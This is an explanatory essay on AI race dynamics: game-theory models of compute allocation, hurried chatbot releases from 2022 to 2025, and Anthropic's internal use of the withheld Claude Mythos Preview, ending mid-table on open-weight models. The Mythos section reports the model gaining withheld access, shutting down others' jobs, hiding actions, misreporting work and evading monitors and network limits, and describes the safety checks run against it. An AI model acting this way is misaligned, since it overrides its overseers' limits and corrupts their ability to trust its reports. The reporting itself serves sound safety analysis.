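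Gan's formulas give the time a lab could gain or lose by moving chips. In the next table, one lab changes its choices while its two rivals stay at the baseline and do not react. The times of 14.6, 22.1 and 69 months are Gan's. The other figures come from applying the same formulas to new cases.

| What the lab does | Finishes training after | Chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 months | 33% |
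| Moves all customer compute to capability research | 14.6 months | 39% |
| Moves all safety compute to capability research | 17.5 months | 34% |
| Moves 20 points of compute from capability to safety research | 21.0 months | 29% |
| Halves its capability research | 22.1 months | 27% |
| Pauses capability research for the first year | 23.2 months | 25% |
| Adopts the common rule's pace alone | 69 months | 1% |

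A lab that abandons safety research gains only half a month, because safety takes so little compute. It would gain more than six times as much by abandoning its customers. This race to train therefore favours carelessness only weakly as long as careful labs use little compute for safety. It favours carelessness strongly only when being careful means going much slower, as in the last row. Even slowing down that much does little for everyone else. When Gan lets the rivals react, they cut their own research from 50% to 35% of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%.

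The year-long pause delays the finish by only about five months because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause. Only early pauses make up this much of the lost time. By the same formulas, a one-month pause after month 15, when most of the danger is still ahead, delays the finish by about 0.85 months.

The biggest omission in Gan's model is that revenue from customers pays for chips. Labs in the model gain compute at a fixed rate whatever they do, so turning customers away does not set back their training. A real lab that turned customers away would soon struggle to buy its next data centre, unless investors were willing to wait. The 3.4 months is therefore best read as the short-term gain from keeping chips for research.

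The source of the compute also determines which date extra safety research delays. Gan finds that a lab can raise its safety share from 5% to 14.8% using only compute that would have served customers. Every capability then arrives on its original date, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%, or to 51% if the lab does most of the safety work early. If the compute comes from capability research instead, each percentage point added to the safety share delays the finish by about 0.11 months. A lab can therefore do much more safety research without falling behind in the race to train if it takes the compute from customers, who will get slower or scarcer service.

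### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

Gan's labs each choose a research share once and keep to it, whereas real companies can respond when they notice a rival speeding up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety, which includes research and public preparedness, advances at a fixed rate, and AI can advance faster. Disaster is possible whenever the more capable of the two firms' models is ahead of safety. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

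The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, firms that care only about profit can hold each other to a safe pace, because a disaster would end their profits too. At intermediate levels, either racing or a safe pace can sustain itself, so a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it. Rivals see the capability only at deployment. A firm that breaks an agreement to go slowly can therefore build a lead throughout the lag before its rival responds, and it keeps much of the benefit afterwards. For an intermediate level of danger, restraint can last only if the lag does not exceed a certain length.

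The following table applies their formula to invented numbers. Safety advances at half of AI's full speed, and firms discount future profits by 10% a year. A year's worth of full-speed progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 30% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25%.

| Yearly rate of disaster when AI is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which both firms can keep to a safe pace |
|---|---|
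| 2% | None: they race even with no lag |
| 3% | 6 months |
| 5% | 2.6 years |
| 15% or more | Any lag |

OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did. Secrecy on that scale could break an agreement between firms that see a small risk of disaster, but not one between firms that see a large risk. Whether an agreement holds depends on the risk the firms perceive to their own profits, so a company that underestimates the danger will be harder to restrain.

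In this version of the model, both profits and danger begin at deployment, so an AI system kept hidden harms nobody. The model therefore shows how secrecy encourages racing, but it does not measure the danger of secret training. If the danger began during training, a firm that cheated would face the risk before it earned anything, which might make cheating less attractive. But a disaster could also happen before the other firm had any evidence of cheating.

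In the earlier *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume the opposite, that all the danger comes from developing the technology and none from using it. In Gan's terms, there is only step hazard. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. If each immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too.

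This reasoning is weaker if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps advancing, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, though, the delay has to average 15 units of time, when a race would last only one unit on average before a disaster.

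Distrust does more damage. If each firm suspects strongly enough that its rival will never stop, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. Faster news can make things worse, since a firm that had planned to stop at the same time as its rival may prefer to wait briefly and see whether the rival stops. In the numerical example, however, this happens only when each firm gives its rival less than about a 12% chance of being willing to stop.

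These results change if danger persists after development stops, as state hazard does. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms then respond to how much each advance adds to the danger rather than to its current level. If a firm discounts the future by 5% a year and already faces a 5% yearly risk of disaster, an advance that permanently adds one percentage point to that risk reduces the firm's future value by about a tenth. If the firm already faces a 15% risk, the same advance reduces that value by only about a twentieth. Companies that already face great danger from existing models may therefore have less reason to stop building more dangerous ones.

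### Is a race to train harder to restrain?

A promise about training is probably harder to check than a promise about release, because a product launch is public, while a company that trains a stronger model in secret may hide its lead for months. Gan notes that such an advance would improve the company's chance of winning the prize even if everyone else kept to a common rule.

Gan's paper on compute allocation cites research showing that outsiders can detect large amounts of compute and that cloud providers can tell whether their chips are training models or serving them. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, so an agreement to limit the total compute used for training would be easier to enforce than one that allowed unlimited safety research, although the second would be more useful.

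In the 2016 model, teams that knew each other's capabilities often took less care, but they chose their safety level once and could not respond to one another. When companies can adjust their speed, seeing a rival's progress also lets them reward restraint. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and the labs in Gan's model would slow down to the pace of the common rule. Gan warns that real publications come late, leave things out and also reach foreign rivals.

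Fudenberg and Koh suggest a less drastic remedy, which is to place outside evaluators in each company to report on its unreleased models. These reports could matter more as companies do more safety work before release. Longer testing before release widens the gap between what a company has and what its rivals can see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this makes restraint in training harder to sustain unless the company reveals its progress in some other way.

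## Hurried releases from ChatGPT to Grok 4, 2022 to 2025

Google had a chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but the public could not use it. Days after ChatGPT appeared, staff at a company meeting asked whether Google had missed its chance. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean replied that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk". Google worried that the system would give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Gizmodo reported that Pichai and Dean also argued that small start-ups had little to lose from such mistakes, while Google could damage trust in its other products.

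Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, was also holding back a chatbot. Perrigo recounts in *Inside Anthropic* that the company finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT came out, and chose to keep testing it internally. Chief executive Dario Amodei feared that a release would start a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had started the race anyway.

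OpenAI won the race to deploy a chatbot although at least two rivals had similar systems, but it is less clear that it won by skipping safety work. Google was protecting its reputation and Anthropic was trying not to provoke its competitors, and more testing would not have removed either concern. The episode is good evidence that the race to deploy favours a developer with less to lose, but weaker evidence that it favours one that tests less. Pichai has since put more weight on safety, saying in 2026 that LaMDA had not been reliable enough to launch, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026).

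ChatGPT's success set off a "code red" at Google. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, and gave it to selected testers, as Fortune (2023) reported. One Google employee who tried Bard called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. In March, Google's AI governance lead, Jen Gennai, overruled a risk evaluation that had found Bard unready and potentially harmful, as Digital Trends reported from the same investigation. Google released Bard that month.

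Google had trained LaMDA long before, so overruling the evaluation sped up only Bard's release. Nobody has published how long the fixes would have taken. If they had taken as long as OpenAI spent preparing GPT-4, Bard would have come out about six months later.

### One model with two release dates

OpenAI was also holding back a stronger model when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had finished training GPT-4 that August, but ChatGPT ran on the older GPT-3.5. The release therefore changed what the public could use but did not advance the capability frontier.

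OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Its *GPT-4 System Card* describes six months of safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. (A system card, or model card, is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and tests.) More than 50 outside experts probed the model for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests and built classifiers, programs that flag forbidden content. In OpenAI's own tests, the finished model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for such content.

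This was mostly release-side safety work, because the capability had existed since August. Some of the time also went into improving the product. The final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems than the versions OpenAI had given to the Alignment Research Center, an outside group that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. Caution therefore delayed the release by six months at most.

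Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, did not wait that long before launching a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, for a limited group of users in February 2023. *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* (Morris, 2023) reports that, after GPT-4's official launch, Microsoft confirmed Bing had been running an early version of the model for five weeks. The early version behaved badly in long conversations. In one, it gave its name as Sydney and declared its love for a *New York Times* columnist. Microsoft then limited users to five inputs per chat and 50 messages a day. OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching so soon, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*.

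Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, defended the public test by saying that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But on 23 November 2022, a user in India had complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but found them similar to Bing's.

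Accounts conflict on what Microsoft was testing in India. Microsoft said in 2023 that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models, which it had begun testing there in late 2020. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Indian users in 2022 without clearance from a joint safety board and against OpenAI's advice. But *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage from the magazine that refers to "an early version of ChatGPT". Microsoft says the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 to review models before release.

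Bing is the clearest test in this history because Microsoft and OpenAI had the same model, GPT-4, and so the same training date. OpenAI trained the model, but by accepting less safety work, Microsoft released it five weeks earlier, or nearly four months earlier if the Indian users had GPT-4.

### From six months of testing to a few days

By 2024 OpenAI had a formal procedure for testing new models for catastrophic risks, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to use it. The company's leaders had set a May launch date. Testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week, and OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing had begun, according to a *Washington Post* investigation that the Sun Journal reprinted. A member of the testing team told the *Post* that a week was enough to complete the tests but "not the best way to do it". OpenAI denied cutting corners.

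The team had rehearsed so that it could begin testing as soon as it received the model. It had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests revealed anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Even a bad result might therefore have left the launch date unchanged, with only the latest improvements left out.

Other testing took much longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. Waiting for them to finish would have delayed the launch by about six weeks. Launching before they finished probably saved less time than that, because OpenAI held back some audio and visual features for further safety work.

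A year later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to evaluate o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Testers had six months with GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that eight people familiar with the matter described the change, and that some of them attributed it to pressure from Meta, Google and xAI.

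OpenAI plausibly saved several weeks to a few months by testing o3 less. A direct comparison with GPT-4 suggests almost six months, but GPT-4's six months also included building safeguards and improving the model. Neither account suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4o or o3 sooner by testing them less.

### Missing safety reports

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the world's best model by many accounts, without a model card. The newsletter Transformer called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. Google DeepMind replied that it had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming" (Fortune, 2025). Three weeks after the launch, it published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (Google, 2025), which left the results of dangerous-capability tests to a later report. An AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome"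 (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). That August, British lawmakers accused the company of breaking a promise made at an international summit (Fortune, 2025).

If Google's account is accurate, releasing the model before its model card saved no testing time. At most, it saved the three weeks Google would have spent waiting for the card. A late report can still do harm, because people use the model before outsiders can check the company's tests, but it gives the developer very little advantage in either race.

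xAI went further with Grok 4 in July 2025, releasing it with no system card at all. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, insisted that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Users soon found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. When they asked for its surname, it could find a viral meme online and answer "MechaHitler". xAI fixed these faults after the launch by changing the model's standing instructions.

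xAI published its first model card and a risk framework later that summer. The safety blog ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, judged that the framework would reduce risk very little. An update to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI apparently added instructions against misuse only in late August, about seven weeks after the launch. Seven weeks is the most that xAI could have saved by postponing this measure, and the actual saving was probably much smaller, because writing such instructions doesn't take long. The time it might have saved by testing less is unknown.

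| Release | What the company shortened or left out | Estimated time saved | Earlier training date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, March 2023 | Fixes after an unfavourable risk evaluation | Up to 6 months | No |
| GPT-4 in Bing, February 2023 | The last part of OpenAI's safety work | 5 weeks | No |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Evaluations and outside testing | Up to 6 weeks | No sign of it |
| o3, April 2025 | Evaluations | Several weeks to a few months | No sign of it |
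| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Publication of the model card | Up to 3 weeks | No |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | System card and some misuse safeguards | Up to 7 weeks, plus any testing skipped | No sign of it |

The estimates compare each release with what the same company (OpenAI for Bing and Bard) did at another time or finished later. They are rough, but the last column is more reliable than the third because the work involved normally takes place on a model that already exists.

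### Did hurried developers get ahead?

The companies that hurried most do not appear from their records to have pulled ahead by late 2026. They should have done so if hurrying gave developers a large advantage in the race to train.

Anthropic gave up the most by waiting, but it caught up within two years. Perrigo notes that Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable publicly available model. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, first.

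OpenAI led with GPT-4 after six months of safety work, and it remained a leading developer after it shortened its tests. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because tests showed that the model could exceed a user's instructions and misreport what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI gave up the launch after it had already trained the model.

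Google gained little from its first hurried release, Bard. Bard ran on LaMDA while Bing already ran on GPT-4, and a faster launch could not make up for a weaker model. Two years later Google had the leading public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google published that model's card three weeks late, but the delay cannot explain the lead because Google had already trained the model by then.

xAI is the best support for the claim that carelessness helps a developer. Scientific American reported that Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across more than 100 academic subjects. That was a strong result in July 2025, only two years after Musk founded the company. But xAI also had an enormous supply of chips. After it became part of SpaceX in 2026, the combined AI business earned more than 95% of its revenue by renting chips to Google and Anthropic, according to the trade-press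 article *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026), though that figure deserves some caution. A company with that much computing power could train a strong model whether or not it published a safety report.

xAI's level of openness has also varied. In April 2026 it published the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) for an intermediate model, covering malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities. Park reports that Grok 4.5 came out three months later without a system card. These changes make it hard to attribute the company's position to its carelessness.

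Independent rankings cover only models that testers can use, so they show who leads in deployment but are only weak evidence of who leads in training. Rankings from late 2022 would have missed GPT-4, which was trained but not yet released. With so few companies, and such large differences in their money, chips and talent, the record can't rule out a small advantage from carelessness. But Anthropic didn't fall behind, as it should have if the advantage were large.

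The comparison least affected by differences in money and research skill is between Microsoft and OpenAI in early 2023. Both had GPT-4, so those differences can't explain why Microsoft released it first. Doing less safety work let Microsoft deploy the model five weeks before OpenAI, but gave it no lead in training.

### How an early release can pay for training

As in the two-lab example, an early release could still help a developer win the next race to train. Customers bring revenue, publicity attracts investors, and conversations with users provide data.

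Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. He expected leading models to cost about $1 billion that year, and the trend suggested about $10 billion for the generation after that. Anthropic needed outside funding to keep up, and one alternative was to sell Claude more aggressively.

The evidence on user data is direct but modest. OpenAI reports that it used data from ChatGPT to make GPT-4 state fewer falsehoods, and data from earlier models' users to make GPT-4 harder to trick into breaking its rules. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 three months before it released ChatGPT, so the ChatGPT data could only refine an existing model. That data made GPT-4 more reliable and easier to release. It is unknown whether such data brought later training runs forward.

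Early release has a larger effect on investment, but much of the money goes to competitors. ChatGPT set off a rush of investment, and by mid-2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion, including money from Amazon and Google. A company that released its chatbot months after OpenAI could therefore still pay for a leading model. Google already had a profitable business and did not need chatbot revenue to train Gemini.

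The main evidence on revenue is Amodei's statement in 2026, reported by NDTV, that holding Claude back had been "very commercially expensive" and had probably lost Anthropic the lead among consumers. Perrigo put the likely cost in the billions of dollars. Amodei has an interest in showing that Anthropic made a sacrifice for safety, though the size of ChatGPT's early lead makes his claim believable. Neither account shows that the lost revenue delayed a training run.

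A rough calculation suggests that rushing a release would add little revenue if it only signed up the same subscribers sooner, but could add a lot if it won subscribers from rivals. ChatGPT's paid version cost $20 a month in early 2023. At that price, if a company skipped some tests and gained one million subscribers five weeks earlier, it would earn an extra $23 million before the cost of serving them, or about 2% of the cost of a $1 billion training run. If being first won it five million subscribers for a year who would otherwise have chosen a rival, it would earn an extra $1.2 billion, enough to pay for the whole run.

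An early release therefore helps with training mainly when it wins customers who stay. ChatGPT probably won such customers, because most people had never used anything like it. GPT-4o, o3 and Grok 4 are less likely to have done so, because their users already had several similar products and could switch when a better one appeared. Saving a few weeks on testing probably gave a developer a smaller lasting advantage in 2025 than in 2022.

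Early releases also affect training by provoking rivals. Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI worried that racing could lower safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner, which it called "acceleration risk". OpenAI reports that it asked forecasters with good track records how to reduce this risk, and they predicted that waiting another six months would help. It launched without the extra delay. Google's code red after ChatGPT is the clearest example of a release provoking a rival, and it led first to Bard and then to Gemini.

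This reaction speeds up the race to train for careful and careless developers alike, so it doesn't favour the careless. Amodei believes Anthropic probably gained the world "a few months" by holding Claude back. If he is right, Anthropic's decision about release delayed training at companies it didn't control.

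## Claude Mythos Preview, trained and used internally but withheld from the public

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, but the company chose not to release it to the public. The public first got access to a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, fifteen weeks later. Most of the dates in the table come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

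| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| Some weeks before 7 April | The first outside partners get access |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives more than 40 further organisations access |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases a successor in two forms: Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners |
| 12 June | After a US government order, Anthropic switches off both for all customers |
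| 26 June | The government allows some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners |

The source for the second row is *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a blog post that quotes Anthropic's launch announcement. By 7 April, many partners had been using the model for several weeks. The partners named at launch included Apple, Microsoft and Google. Google competes with Anthropic in both races.

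Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. When someone asks Fable 5 for help with hacking or high-risk biology, a classifier blocks the request, and Anthropic's apps pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 is only modestly better at cyberattacks than Mythos Preview. So in June the public got roughly Mythos-level ability for most work, but not for hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in September.

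The June withdrawal was the government's decision. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's foreign employees, so it restricted internal use too. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off everyone. It later reported that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and it trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

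### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of its skill at hacking. In Anthropic's tests, the model found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human help. In one test, it had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed this twice in several hundred attempts at a similar task, while Mythos Preview did it very reliably. It was also the first model to complete an outside tester's simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert more than ten hours. But it failed on a simulated industrial network, and the simulations lacked many of the defences that real networks have.

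The same skill is useful for repairing software, so Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software and restricted them to cybersecurity work. The danger Anthropic wanted to avoid depends on who outside the company can use the model, so it is a danger of the race to deploy.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview. A less cautious company with the same written policy could have released the model in April.

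Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public version. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. Government agencies, outside organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break them. The company also set its classifiers broadly enough to block many harmless requests, so that a trick that got slightly past them would still not unlock the dangerous abilities. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported the launch on 9 June.

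This was large-scale release-side safety work. Moving staff to it may also have slowed other projects, including research on later models, but Anthropic has not said which teams they came from.

### A one-day test before internal use

Anthropic also added a safety step before its own staff used the model. Previously, staff could use a new version in agentic tools as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. These tools let a model run commands and edit files by itself, sometimes with little supervision. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic worried a misaligned model could act against it from inside Anthropic's systems. The company therefore kept the first usable version out of these tools for 24 hours while only a small group tested it.

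Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen checks in parallel:

- They put the model through a large set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and repeated some of them while suppressing its internal signs of recognising a test.
- They measured how well it could evade safeguards, and how much reasoning it could do without writing anything down.
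- They looked for signs that it was doing badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities.
- They replayed a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents.
- They reviewed its recent behaviour in RL.
- Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team found no evidence of a consistent hidden goal and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys, even under pressure. However, the model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out or knowingly submitted a wrong proof.

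The test missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only after staff began using the model widely. Anthropic gives several reasons. The worst actions happened during long tasks on networked computers, which are hard to reproduce in its automated tests. A small group of testers could not cover the variety of tasks that the whole company would try. The short deadline also encouraged testers to look for blatant failures.

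The problem was worse because the behaviour was rare. When Anthropic later monitored sessions with its coding tool, it found clear cases of the model covering up its actions in fewer than one in a million. If a behaviour occurs once in a million sessions, a test of 100,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance would take three million sessions. Testers can improve these odds by creating situations that provoke the behaviour, but only if they know which situations to create. Replaying old requests probably helped little, because staff had written those requests for weaker models and gave Mythos Preview harder work and more freedom.

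### What went wrong during internal use

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in its staff's use of the model. In most of them, the model took reckless measures to finish an assigned task. It obtained access that staff had deliberately withheld, published internal technical material, and shut down other people's evaluation jobs along with the one it had been asked to stop. In rare cases it also tried to hide what it had done. Nearly all the incidents, and all the most severe ones, involved early versions.

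Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unacceptable means, not pursuing a goal of its own. But the company admits that at first it was "not aware of the level of risk that these earlier models posed". It had also shared some of these versions with outside pilot users, though it received no reports of serious incidents from them.

The danger first appeared during the RL run, before the one-day test and long before any question of release. In about 0.01% of RL attempts, the model got around network restrictions and downloaded data that made its task easier. Anthropic saw this and similar cheating, but could not tell whether it would carry over to real work.

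After the incidents, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised the model for gaining unauthorised access, destroying things or doing more than the user had asked, according to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Some tasks began after the model had apparently already misbehaved, and taught it to admit this and avoid making things worse. Anthropic considers the final version much better, but not completely free of such misbehaviour. By its measures, this was the best-aligned model it had released, but also the one likely to pose the greatest alignment risk. Anthropic explains this by comparing the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

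Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. For example, a technical fault exposed the model's private reasoning to the programs that scored it in about 8% of reinforcement learning attempts. This could teach a model to make its reasoning look good to the scorer, which would make that reasoning less useful for catching bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't believe these errors created a significant safety risk with Mythos Preview, but says the same standard of care would be insufficient for much more capable models.

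Anthropic's policy was also looser about internal use than about release. When Anthropic publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, it had to publish a discussion of the risks. For an internal model, it had 30 days after deciding that the model posed significant additional risk. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* points out that the policy set no deadline for that decision. Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. The post concludes that giving partners earlier access probably broke the rule on public deployment, but that whether internal use broke the policy is too ambiguous to settle. Its argument about partners is plausible, though it depends on what "publicly" means, which the policy does not define.

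### A day inside the company, weeks outside it

The test delayed agentic internal use by one day, but caution about release caused a much longer delay. The final version of Mythos Preview existed by 7 April, so Anthropic could have released it at least nine weeks before Fable 5. It could have released the early version as soon as staff had it, fifteen weeks before Fable 5. The delay in releasing the hacking ability had reached 27 weeks by 1 September and was still growing.

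In the earlier two-lab example, if the labs were otherwise equally careful, a lab that skipped a one-day test would raise its chance of being first to use the model internally from 50% to 50.4%. Skipping a delay of nine to fifteen weeks would raise its chance of releasing first from 50% to between 75% and 87%.

Anthropic may have been most careful about release because release could let outsiders use the model for hacking, the danger it had identified. It may also be that delaying internal use sets a company back more in the race to train. Staff cannot use the model for their own research while they wait, whereas withholding it from customers mainly costs revenue. Anthropic has not published enough about its decision to distinguish between these explanations.

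### What a careless rival would have gained

A rival that skipped both the release-side work and the one-day test would have gained nine to fifteen more weeks of revenue from the public, but it would not have trained an equivalent model any sooner.

It is harder to estimate how much a careless rival would have saved during training. Before training, Anthropic checked its tasks for scoring errors that a model could exploit. During training, it reviewed several hundred thousand records of the model's attempts, mostly by having an older model summarise them. Skipping these checks would have saved computing power and staff time, but Anthropic hasn't published how much delay they caused. Anthropic added new tasks that discouraged reckless behaviour after it already had a usable version of the model. Leaving them out might have produced a final version sooner, but the dangerous ability would have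 appeared on the same date.

There is little sign that Anthropic lost its technical lead by withholding Mythos Preview from the public. At the end of June, it described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among less capable models. Anthropic made this comparison itself and could not include rivals' unreleased models.

One of Fable 5's safeguards may even have helped Anthropic in the race to train. Its classifiers detect requests for help with building frontier AI models, such as designing the systems that run large training jobs. Anthropic says it does not want to speed up developers whose models pose similar risks but who may have weaker safeguards. The restriction also protects Anthropic's lead, since its own staff can use the model for such work.

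### Did internal use reduce the danger or create it?

On the favourable reading, monitored internal use was a form of safety work. In the months before public release, it revealed reckless behaviour that a dozen specialised checks had missed, and it did so among employees who could review the model's work and repair the damage. Anthropic then used what it had learned to improve the training. If it had released the early version to the public, the same reckless actions would have happened on the computers of people much less able to notice or reverse them.

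On a critical reading, Anthropic protected outsiders from misuse but did almost nothing about the earlier danger from internal use. It gave a model with exceptional hacking skills wide access to the company's work after one day of testing, and it had underestimated the risk. Delaying the public release could not have prevented the internal incidents, which is the weakness of release testing that METR had pointed out in 2025. Much of Anthropic's monitoring also examined the model's actions only afterwards, which helps only if the damage can be undone.

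The favourable reading fits what happened with Mythos Preview, because the incidents were small and the company learned from them, but it is much weaker as a plan for more dangerous models. Anthropic wrote that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent", and that safety measures must improve faster as models become more capable. The lessons also had limited effect on the next model, Mythos 5, which got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview in early internal use, although Anthropic judged the overall alignment risk to be unchanged.

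A longer test by the same small group might not have found much more, since the worst behaviour appeared only with large numbers of varied tasks. Anthropic could instead have let many employees use the model for two weeks without access to sensitive systems. That would have taken two of the fifteen weeks between internal use and Fable 5's release. But the company would have gone those two weeks without the model's full help with its own research, a delay that a careless rival would have avoided.

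## Open-weight models, whose developers can train second and still release first

Anthropic could keep the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview from the public, but it could not stop another developer from training a model with similar ability and releasing the weights. Several companies publish the weights of their best models, and anyone with enough chips can then run those models without permission. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Amazon and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek also publish weights.

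Open-weight developers usually reach a given capability months after the leaders. They can still be the first to offer it to everyone without restrictions, because the leaders may never do so.

### How far behind the leaders are they?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag in overall ability behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when the public could first use a closed model with at least the same score to when the open model's weights came out. The scores came from an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Kimi's weights. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

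The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a combined index of cyber tests from their research group, Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result in its own tests of an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

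| Measure | Open-weight model | Closed model it matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
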